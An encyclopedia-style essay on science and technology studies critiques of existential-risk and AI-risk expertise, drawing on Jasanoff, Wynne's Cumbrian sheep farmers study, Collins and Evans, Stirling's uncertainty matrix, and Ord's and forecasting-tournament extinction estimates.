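# Science and technology studies critiques of existential-risk and AI risk expertise

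## How STS looks at experts, and what existential-risk research claims to know

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how people make, trust and govern scientific knowledge and technologies. It took shape in the 1970s, mostly among sociologists, historians, anthropologists and philosophers. Existential-risk research, a younger and smaller field, studies the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future prospects. In the past decade, much of its funding has gone to work on one possible cause, advanced artificial intelligence, and since 2023 governments have taken advice from people who work on AI risk. Critics, some from STS and many more borrowing from it, object to how those people reason, what they care about, and the authority they have acquired.

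### How STS scholars work

STS scholars mostly do case studies. They follow one dispute, accident or technology closely, through documents, interviews and time on site, and ask how the people involved settled what to believe. Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger traced how NASA's engineers and managers came, launch by launch, to accept the damage to rocket seals that eventually destroyed the craft. The method yields detail that a survey would miss, but it generalises badly, because one case can show that experts sometimes go wrong in a certain way but not how often.

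Two ideas guide much of this work. The first is the rule of symmetry, set out by the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor in 1976, which holds that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of causes. A historian applying it to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the skull, would look for ambition, training and class loyalty in both its followers and the anatomists who rejected it. The second is boundary work, the effort to mark some people or claims as scientific and others as not. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated drawing that line as a practical matter for scientists, who gain authority, careers and protection from political interference by doing so. Physicists did boundary work in 1989 when they dismissed cold fusion as bad science rather than as an ordinary mistake. Gieryn (1998),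 in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, found no stable criteria that separate science from everything else in all such disputes, though this doesn't mean that cold fusion works.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's STS programme, and Sang-Hyun Kim supplied a concept that later writers on AI risk have borrowed. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim 2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so needed "containment". South Korean governments presented nuclear power as "atoms for development", a way to build the nation. The legal limits on liability illustrate the difference. South Korea's was about 6 million dollars in 1975, and after two increases it was still far below the American total of 10 billion. The two states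 also responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

In 2009, Jasanoff and Kim introduced the sociotechnical imaginary as an idea about nations. Jasanoff extended it to companies, social movements and professional societies in *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, the book they edited in 2015, as Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future* (2025). Under the later definition, an imaginary is a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, performs in public and backs with institutions, and that ties a social order to advances in science and technology. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, one person's vision does not qualify until others adopt it and start working to bring it about. By that rule, a philosopher's book about superintelligent machines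 is not an imaginary, but a vision backed by foundations, research centres and companies may be.

Although the concept is about desirable futures, it can also cover a vision of averting disaster, such as extinction. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible*, quotes a passage from the 2015 book that allows for "resistance against the undesirable".

Hendriks and his co-authors found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the concept's two founding works, and kept 306 articles that used it substantively. However, Rudek points out that the definition doesn't explain why or how a particular vision comes to be a collective one. Matthew Paskins, reviewing the book for the British Society for Literature and Science (2017), complained that its contributors say little about the songs, newspapers and stories through which people come to share a vision. The concept is therefore better at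 describing shared visions than at explaining how they arise. A critic who applies it to AI risk shows that a group holds a vision and has institutions behind it. This was also true of the people who eradicated smallpox, so it is not by itself a reason to doubt the group's claims.

### Jasanoff's four questions

Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, argued that modern governments had focused on developing "technologies of hubris", predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis that make an uncertain world look manageable. She found three faults in them. Analysts concentrate on what they can specify and grow overconfident in the result. They decide among themselves what counts as objective analysis, so the public doesn't get to debate the value judgements built into the method. They also learn only lessons that fit their starting assumptions. For example, after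 the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in 1984, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a plant moves between very different industrial cultures.

Existential-risk researchers would accept much of this. Jasanoff objected that well-defined, short-term dangers crowd out vague, long-term ones, and these researchers give a similar reason for having their field. She cites Bill Joy in her footnotes, the computer scientist who warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that new technologies might make humans an endangered species.

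She proposed technologies of humility to complement prediction. These are ways of making decisions that start from the limits of foresight. They focus on four points, each with a question for anyone assessing a risk.

Examining how an issue is framed means asking what problem we are trying to solve and what we have left out. Regulators who test chemicals one at a time don't learn how dozens of them together affect the people who breathe and swallow them, however good each test is.

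Vulnerability concerns who gets hurt and why. Assessors commonly classify people by biological susceptibility. Jasanoff wanted them to also consider history, place and social ties, which help determine who recovers, and to let the people at risk take part in the analysis.

Distribution concerns who benefits and who loses, a question Jasanoff thought governments had mostly avoided. Europe briefly considered a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, a test of its social and economic effects, but dropped it, and the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

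Learning also raises the questions of how we can know and whose account of past failures we accept. Even when everyone agrees that something failed, those in power and those at the margins may blame different causes, so she wanted societies to compare the explanations rather than look for a single one.

Jasanoff's questions apply unevenly to extinction. The distribution question can seem irrelevant when everybody dies, but it still matters for who bears the burden of precautions and who survives a collapse short of extinction. The learning question is harder to apply, because Jasanoff had in mind disasters that a society can reflect on afterward, and extinction leaves nobody to reflect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made that point in 2002, arguing that trial and error cannot work for a catastrophe that happens once. I think this is the best reply existential-risk researchers have to the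 humility programme, but it covers only the learning question, and the framing question still fully applies to them.

Jasanoff also wanted the public involved, both because wider engagement would improve the analysis and because participation belongs to democracy as "a standard operating procedure". The first reason can be checked against evidence, and she conceded that some of it is discouraging because openness can inflame a controversy, with each side picking apart the other's data. The second would hold even if public involvement did not improve the analysis. She called her four points pebbles thrown into a pond, their force untested.

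### Existential-risk research

Scientists worried about human extinction long before existential risk became a field of study. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) gives a central place to veterans of the Manhattan Project, who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and published its Doomsday Clock two years later. The founders believed that public pressure was the way to make politicians act responsibly.

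The modern field began among philosophers. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is a matter of fact, but judging whether potential has been curtailed requires a view of what humanity ought to become. Bostrom's list of catastrophes reflected his view, since it included a future in which people live on but never develop into "posthumanity", beings with capacities far beyond ours. A reader who doesn't consider that future a catastrophe accepts only the extinction half of his definition.

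Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the history of existential-risk research into three overlapping waves. Researchers in the first shared a transhumanist outlook, hoping to use technology to surpass human limits. The second grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and with longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the far future. Researchers in the third study how global systems break down and are less interested in ethics.

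Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012. Few STS scholars joined either institution.

AI safety developed alongside these centres. Around 2000 it was the concern of a small American non-profit, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership, donors with ties to effective altruism paid for research posts and training, and the leading AI companies built their own safety teams. The AI safety community now includes researchers, funders, online forums and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. AI safety became an issue in international politics in 2023. That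 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China were among the signatories of a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

Existential-risk researchers claim to know that a certain chain of events could end in catastrophe, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. These claims need different kinds of support. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that estimated a 61 per cent chance that nuclear war would have broken out between 1945 and 2011, and they add that we may never know the real probability. Nuclear war was clearly possible in those years, but the 61 per cent figure is open to doubt.

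### Three kinds of criticism

Criticism of such claims also comes in different kinds, which critics often mix within a paragraph.

An analytic gap is an error or omission that anyone who shares the field's aims would have reason to correct. Suppose an assessor estimates the dangers from engineered pandemics and AI separately, and never asks whether one would weaken our defences against the other. This is the same mistake as testing chemicals one at a time, which misses their combined effects. People who most want to prevent extinction should be especially eager to fix it.

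A value disagreement is a disagreement about what matters, or how much, that more evidence would not settle. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to spend a million pounds on preventing an unlikely extinction or on fighting malaria this year, because one gives full weight to people who might live in a thousand years and the other gives them little.

A legitimacy claim is about who is entitled to decide, however accurate the experts are. Even if a company's researchers correctly estimate that a new system has a one in a thousand chance of causing disaster, and its directors think the benefits are worth the risk, a citizen can object that nobody authorised the directors to accept that risk for her.

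Criticisms of what a risk estimate leaves out are harder to classify. One complaint is that people who estimate extinction risk ignore the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions or surveillance. This omission is an analytic gap if present harms make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by eroding trust in institutions. Otherwise the estimate is no worse for it, and the critic's real point is that present harms deserve more attention than extinction risk. Readers need the critic's full argument to tell which is meant.

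### Where a belief came from, and whether it is true

Much STS-inspired criticism traces the AI safety community's beliefs to science fiction, transhumanism and Silicon Valley money. These histories may be accurate, but judging whether a belief is true by its origins is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The STS principle of symmetry also rules out this inference, because if true and false beliefs both have social causes, finding a social cause cannot tell us which kind a belief is.

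The idea that humans could die out has a traceable, recent history. Beard and Torres give four reasons why it did not emerge earlier: naturalists long denied that any species went extinct, people set humanity apart from nature, religion monopolised thinking about the end of the world, and until the later twentieth century scientists agreed on almost no threats that could kill everyone. Some of these reasons are social, but that does not mean humans can't die out. The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere also began in a particular social group, the physicists who were building the bomb. A calculation dispelled it by showing that the burning air would lose energy faster than it released it.

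The origins of a claim matter when people have to take it on trust. If funders mainly support researchers who already think the danger is high, agreement among those researchers is weaker evidence for an outsider than it seems. The same applies to industry scientists who find the danger negligible. Neither concern weakens an argument that the outsider can check for herself.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) shows both the use and the limit of the approach. It compares one manifesto each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers stress present harms. As symmetry requires, it asks the same questions of all three, critics included: what future does the text promise, who wins and loses, and how much choice do people have? None of these questions tests whether MIRI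 is right that a misaligned superintelligence would disempower humanity, so the paper's case against "speculative dogmatism" needs support from outside the comparison.

### Who the critics are

Neither of those two authors works in an STS department. Oldenburg is at a centre for the philosophy of AI and Papyshev is in a department of government. Many other critics also come from outside STS. Émile Torres is a philosopher who co-wrote the history of existential-risk research's three waves and is one of that field's harshest opponents. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased systems through her Algorithmic Justice League, are computer scientists. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were existential-risk researchers themselves when their 2021 critique caused a stir in the field. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist of race and technology, can be counted both inside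 and outside STS.

There are fewer scholars from STS itself, and most of them made their arguments about other technologies. Besides Jasanoff, Kim, Gieryn and Bloor, they include Andy Stirling, who distinguishes risk from uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, and Brian Wynne, who studied what Cumbrian sheep farmers knew about their hills that government scientists did not.

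## The Cumbrian sheep farmers: when local knowledge corrected the experts

After the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in April 1986, thunderstorms in early May washed radioactive caesium out of the air onto the British uplands. Ministers and government scientists dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government stopped hill farmers in Cumbria, in the Lake District of northern England, from selling their sheep.

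Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, drew on more than 50 interviews with farmers, their wives, officials and scientists to explain why the farmers stopped believing what scientists told them. His study became the standard example of lay knowledge, or what people without formal credentials know from work, place or experience. Nisbet (2026), a specialist at the International Commission on Radiological Protection, revisits the same events in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

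### Three weeks that became 26 years

On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hills where the sheep graze. The legal limit was 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

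The forecast relied on lambs excreting caesium quickly. The concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels would drop below the limit in about a week, and one at 3,300 within three weeks, provided it stopped swallowing fresh caesium. The scientists expected this because they thought the soil would bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass. They had learned this from alkaline clay soils in the lowlands, but the fells have acid, peaty soils in which caesium stays chemically mobile. Grass roots kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it, so the levels in their meat stayed high.

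On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. Nisbet counts about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom under the first restrictions, with more than four million sheep, roughly a fifth of the national flock. By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by about 90 per cent, but it hardly changed over the next ten years. The last restrictions did not end until 1 June 2012.

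The sheep still contained caesium when the restrictions ended, but the test had changed. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over food safety from the ministry, stopped asking whether each sheep was under 1,000 becquerels and asked what dose of radiation the people most exposed through eating this lamb would receive. That dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the 1 millisievert that regulators commonly use as a reference level. The restrictions therefore lasted 26 years partly because the government kept using a fixed limit and partly because of the chemistry of peat.

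### What the farmers knew

A hill farm earns most of its yearly income by selling lambs in late summer and autumn, before they eat the little good grass in the valley. The scientists still expected contamination levels to fall, so they advised farmers to keep the lambs on that cleaner valley grass and sell later. One farmer said the grass would be "reduced to a desert in days". The ewes needed it too, so farmers who followed the advice also sacrificed the next year's lambs. Some who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period. Those who sold got very little, since buyers could not slaughter a marked sheep until it passed a test. Many lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, kept them until they were clean, and resold them at a large profit.

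Scientists also ran a field trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. They spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots and tested the sheep from each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fell would lose condition behind a fence and spoil the experiment. The scientists went ahead but, according to Wynne, later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given. He adds in his notes, though, that the experimenters did report that the sheep lost weight but suggested that the bentonite might have caused it.

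The advice about valley grass is the clearer case, and it reflects an analytic gap. The ministry wanted to keep contaminated lamb off the market without ruining the farms, but its advice made ruin more likely.

In Wynne's account, scientists rather than farmers discovered the mistake about the soil, over the next two years, as they looked for reasons why the contamination levels would not fall. Some ecologists told his team that they had known all along and had warned the government, but that official advisers who thought mainly in terms of physics ignored them. Wynne calls the question of who knew "extremely complex" and leaves it open. If the ecologists were right, other scientists could have corrected the worst error of the episode, and the government needed to hear from more kinds of specialist. The farmers could correct the plan for living with the contamination, but they had no way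 of knowing how long it would last.

### The deficit model

In the 1980s, scientists and officials often assumed that people objected to a technology or to official advice because they lacked the facts or couldn't follow them, and that explaining the facts better would restore trust. STS scholars call this the deficit model. Wynne thought a 1985 Royal Society report on the public understanding of science relied on it, and that the Cumbrian case refuted the model.

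The farmers' distrust came largely from what they had seen. The same experts had told them there would be no effects, and then that the effects would last three weeks, and had admitted neither mistake. Farmers who helped with the monitoring saw how much the readings varied. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the official retested them. The farmers also asked the ministry for caesium readings taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl, which they needed to check its claim that the fells had been clean. The ministry sent them readings from after the accident, and then some earlier ones from the coast.

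The request mattered because the area that stayed restricted was next to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing complex. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Many farmers privately suspected that the caesium on their land came from Sellafield. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio between them indicates the age of the material. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one for Chernobyl and about ten to one for Sellafield. The scientists presented the result as clear-cut. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

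The farmers were right that there was older contamination on the fells, though the admission does not make Sellafield the main source. One farmer thought the caesium had arrived in steam from the plant's cooling towers, but there was little evidence for this, even though low cloud can deposit radioactive material on hillsides. The farmers did lack some relevant facts, and Wynne allowed that some of them probably expected too much of science. Better explanations might have corrected the steam theory, but they would not have given anyone a reason to trust a ministry that had been wrong twice. The deficit model therefore does not explain the farmers' distrust.

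Wynne also argued that people judge scientific advice through their social relationships, and that the farmers were defending their identity as specialists against experts who did not recognise their skill. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questioned how much this adds. A run of failed forecasts would make most people sceptical, whatever their sense of identity. Identity does help explain why the farmers would not voice their suspicions to journalists, since many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield.

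Wynne (2004), in *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?*, the Spanish version of his 1996 essay on the case, argued more generally that people who do not openly object do not necessarily trust the experts. He also described how residents near Sellafield noticed an excess of childhood leukaemia in the 1970s. Officials rejected the claim, and the health authority refused to give its data to an investigator working for environmental groups. After a television documentary in 1983, an official inquiry confirmed the excess but could not establish a cause. From then on, people routinely spoke as if the inquiry had discovered the excess.

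### Collins and Evans on who counts as an expert

Collins and Evans (2002) argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that once STS accepted that people like the sheep farmers could improve on government scientists, it had no grounds for limiting who gets a say in technical decisions. In their deliberately crude history, a first wave of social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s took scientists' authority for granted. A second wave, from the 1970s, showed how much social judgement goes into science and made the case for opening technical decisions to people who are not certified experts. Collins and Evans accepted that case, which solved what they called the Problem of Legitimacy, but it left the Problem of Extension, the question of how far participation should go.

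Collins and Evans defined expertise by what people can do. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to a field. Someone with interactional expertise can talk productively with its specialists but can't do their work, roughly like a sociologist after long fieldwork among physicists. Collins and Evans rejected the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. On their account, the Cumbrian farmers were a small group of experts without certificates, whose knowledge was as specialised as the scientists'. They therefore saw the case as a meeting of two groups of experts, and as little evidence about the public at large.

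A thought experiment shows the difference between expertise and rights. Suppose that just before Chernobyl some London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had a stake in what happened to the sheep because they owned them, but the farmers would still have been the ones who understood the sheep.

The farmers did not need to learn radiochemistry. Only one side had to understand the other, and Collins and Evans thought this duty fell on the scientists because they were putting the advice together. If the scientists failed to do so, a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist might have spoken for the farmers. AIDS activists in San Francisco instead learned the language of clinical research themselves and gained a voice in how treatments were tested.

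The same reasoning can favour less participation. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind it used for spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the damage worse, but viewers were in no position to notice that they were missing.

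The scheme is useful, but Collins and Evans overstate the farmers' expertise when they credit them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. The farmers knew about sheep and grass, but they had no chance to learn how caesium affected either, because nobody can see or taste it and scientists had done little or no monitoring on the high fells before 1986.

Collins and Evans also admit that they say almost nothing about which fields contain real expertise. They exclude astrology by appealing to what Western scientific society accepts. That standard causes no problem in the Cumbrian case, where nobody doubted that people could have expertise in soils or sheep, but it is less useful for existential-risk research, where critics dispute whether anyone has the relevant expertise.

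### Wynne's answer

The argument continued in the June 2003 issue of *Social Studies of Science*, with replies from Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, and Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, and a rejoinder from Collins and Evans (2003), in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*. Wynne stated his objection most clearly in a later paper, *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), which said that his critics had mistaken his subject. He agreed that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training, but denied that public disputes are mainly about who knows more. In his view, people disagree with experts over what is at stake, and so over which questions need answering. Calling such a dispute a "risk issue" assumes that risk is all the public cares about. On that assumption, anyone who still disagrees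 with the experts must have misunderstood the risk, and so the deficit model keeps coming back in new forms.

This is a legitimacy claim, about who may decide what an assessment is for. Collins and Evans would leave such matters to politics and technical questions to experts. Wynne replied that the two can't be separated so neatly, because officials present such choices to the public as if they were pure science. The limit of 1,000 becquerels, for example, looked technical, but it was also a decision about how much caution to ask of consumers and how much hardship to ask of farmers. But the food agency did eventually separate the two. It calculated the dose, discussed the findings with farmers and their unions, and held a public consultation before it lifted the restrictions. So the separation Collins and Evans want seems possible, but nobody made it in 1986, and it took more than two decades.

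### How the account has held up

Nisbet confirms that the assumption about the soil was mistaken, and she calls the government's first response flawed, top-down and dismissive of the farmers' expertise. Her judgement carries some weight because it comes from within radiation protection. But her account of the farmers' feelings in the early years relies heavily on Wynne's 1989 and 1992 articles, so it doesn't independently confirm his.

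She adds that relations later improved as farmers helped to take the measurements and discussed the results with the monitoring teams. The farmers came to trust a local ecological research institute whose scientists were open about what they did not know, which fits Wynne's claim that false certainty had caused much of the damage. Some younger farmers, who had grown up with the restrictions, saw the tests as a necessary evil that kept customers confident.

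In 1997 scientists from the national radiation protection board asked farmers and other groups about alternatives to the restrictions, including dosing the sheep with Prussian blue, which reduces how much caesium the gut absorbs. Many of the proposals failed because they would have harmed sensitive land or the lamb's image as a natural product, cost too much, or not worked on a large scale. The farmers helped to rule out bad options, but the restrictions stayed for another 15 years.

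### When local knowledge improves an assessment

Cumbria is one of several cases in which, according to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, local people were more sensitive to local realities than the experts were. The paper also notes that such cases had become favoured places to study public discontent. They provide little evidence of how often local people are wrong, but they are useful for asking what advantages the farmers had.

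The farmers had worked with these animals on this land for years and had learned the craft from the generation before. They also got repeated feedback, since a farmer who kept too many lambs on the valley grass would see the results in his ewes and in the next year's flock. The scientists had treated conditions as uniform when they varied from one valley to the next. One farmer complained that they thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". But the farmers had no feedback about the caesium itself, and their theories about where it came from were a mixture of good and bad guesses.

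Nobody can check forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as human extinction, against the event itself and adjust them. Lay people therefore lack the advantage the farmers had, but so do credentialled forecasters.

Some direct experience is still relevant, because a catastrophe would affect hospitals, power grids, laboratories and food supplies, and the people who run these have learned from breakdowns and near misses how they behave under strain. But someone must still reason from small failures to a very large one. The ministry's scientists took a similar step when they wrongly applied accurate knowledge of clay soils to peat.

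Local knowledge can also correct assessments of events that have never occurred, because those assessments can still overlook local facts. If a model of an engineered pandemic assumes that every laboratory follows its safety rules, a technician whose laboratory does not can say so, but only if she can see that the model makes this assumption. Ecologists could fault the three-week forecast because it depended on a particular kind of soil, but they could not have checked a probability given without its assumptions.

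## One in six: putting numbers on human extinction

The best-known estimate of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, accounted for most of this risk, at one in ten. Ord gave engineered pandemics one in 30, nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets one in a million.

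### What Ord meant by one in six

*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which he was a trustee. Asked how seriously people should take his figure of one in six, Ord replied that where scientists had a number they could stand by, such as the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth, he had reported it. The one in six and the figures behind it were his own subjective estimates, and he didn't expect his evidence to compel anyone to share them. But he thought it "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these dangers and describe them only in words, since readers could not tell whether a "serious" risk meant one in a million or something far higher.

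Ord's 10 per cent figure for AI is the product of two estimates. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of its future. In the book he took the 50 per cent from the general view of AI experts, but the 20 per cent was his own. Changing the 20 per cent to 2 per cent would lower the figure for AI to 1 per cent.

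The estimate also allows for people responding to the danger. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, Ord would put the total at about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which we will probably remove.

Like Bostrom, Ord counts more than extinction. His estimate also includes a permanent dystopia and a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Even friendly readers overlook this. The introduction to the interview gave his estimate as a one in six chance of humanity's future "being extinguished", and Wiblin described the table in the book as listing chances of human extinction.

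*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an admirer of the book, raised two further doubts. Ord had written that each number "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which the writer found remarkably precise for such a subject. The writer also couldn't tell what "unaligned AI" covered. It might mean only systems that seize power from their makers, or it might also include systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner or make a catastrophic mistake while trying to help. If Ord left some of these out, his total for AI should be higher than one in ten.

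### Stirling's matrix

Andy Stirling argued in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, that experts who advise governments turn what they don't know into measurable risk because they are under pressure to give a single definitive answer. He sorted incomplete knowledge by how well we know the probabilities and how well we know the possibilities, meaning what could happen and how to describe and compare the outcomes.

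| | Possible outcomes well understood | Possible outcomes poorly understood or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well understood** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities poorly understood** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Risk covers such things as road accidents, airline safety and familiar diseases. Events of these kinds happen often in similar conditions, so analysts can use their frequency as a probability. Stirling accepted that standard risk assessment gives useful answers in these cases, although even familiar systems can produce surprises.

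Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for saying how likely each one is. Stirling took the distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one that it is not really an uncertainty at all. In such situations, Stirling wanted experts to present optimistic and pessimistic interpretations side by side, with the assumptions behind each.

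Ambiguity arises when people disagree about what the outcomes are or how to judge them. Regulators looking at a genetically modified crop can ask whether it is safe, whether it is the safest option, or whether it is worse than what farmers use now. The answers may differ even when everyone accepts the same data.

Ignorance means not knowing what we don't know. For decades, chemists thought the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols were inert and harmless, and nobody had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. A probability calculation can't include an outcome that nobody has thought of, so Stirling recommended keeping options open. He asked how easily people could reverse a decision, and whether they were pursuing several approaches at once.

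The cells describe what people know about a hazard, so the same hazard can fall in different cells for different people or at different times. Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, calls uncertainty a state of knowledge rather than "a condition out there in the world". He cites nuclear reactors as a case where experts treated uncertainty as risk. Regulators' models suggested that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl and the three meltdowns at Fukushima, the actual rate was more than once in 4,000 reactor-years.

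One could object that a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, but counting two accidents instead of four would still give a rate of about one in 8,000, 125 times what the models predicted. The example undermines the models, but Stirling made his point by replacing a bad probability with a better one.

### Four hazards in the matrix

An asteroid strike comes closest to risk in Stirling's sense. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids more than ten kilometres across that come near the Earth. The chance of being hit by one in an average century is about one in 1.5 million, and it is far lower for the next century because none of the known asteroids is on course to hit us. Comets are harder to spot. The effects of a strike are also less certain than its probability. In a review of the evidence, *Extinction of the human species*,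 ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that some scholars think groups of people would survive even an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

The survival of *Homo sapiens* for about 2,000 centuries also limits how high the combined risk from natural hazards could be. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true figure must be much lower than 1 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk analyst Seth Baum's caution that we cannot infer from our ancestors' survival how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

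Nuclear war is mainly a case of uncertainty. People know roughly what it would involve, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war with these weapons, so there is no frequency to calculate, and the conditions keep changing. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the danger had risen since his book because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likely end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States. Scientists also disagree about the consequences. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, while another team expects much less soot in the atmosphere and so a milder effect. Ord knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, so his estimate of one in 1,000 partly reflects the possibility that scientists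 have missed one.

An engineered pandemic falls between uncertainty and ignorance. Some possibilities are familiar, such as a modified virus escaping from a laboratory, but the worst depend on what somebody will invent and whether anyone will want to use it. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life and which might evade immune systems. An assessor listing biological dangers twenty years earlier would probably have left them out. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares Ord's estimate of one in 30 with an earlier paper that called extinction from an engineered pandemic extremely unlikely, and thinks robust probabilities are not possible here.

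Loss of control over AI falls mostly under ignorance. There is no record of similar events or accepted theory from which to calculate its probability, and people disagree about whether it would mean a system seizing power, a gradual and irreversible handover of decisions, or something else. The list of possibilities has also changed quickly. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems were agents trained to win games. By 2024 they were language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about human values and were not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on no longer directly applied. He expected people to build agents out of them, as companies since have.

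Ord gave a one in 30 chance to "unforeseen" dangers that people might create. Including them is reasonable, because scientists identified most of the threats on his list within the past hundred years and we should expect them to find more. But that history gives little help in choosing between one in 30 and one in 3,000.

### The 2022 tournament

When there are no past cases to count, researchers often ask experts for their probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. The largest such exercise on extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods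 of up to about two years.

Participants answered 172 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups' median answers were far apart.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
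| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists' median estimate was 3 per cent. Ord's estimate for AI, one in ten, is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure, though he was estimating a wider set of outcomes. For nuclear war, his estimate of 0.1 per cent was close to the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent.

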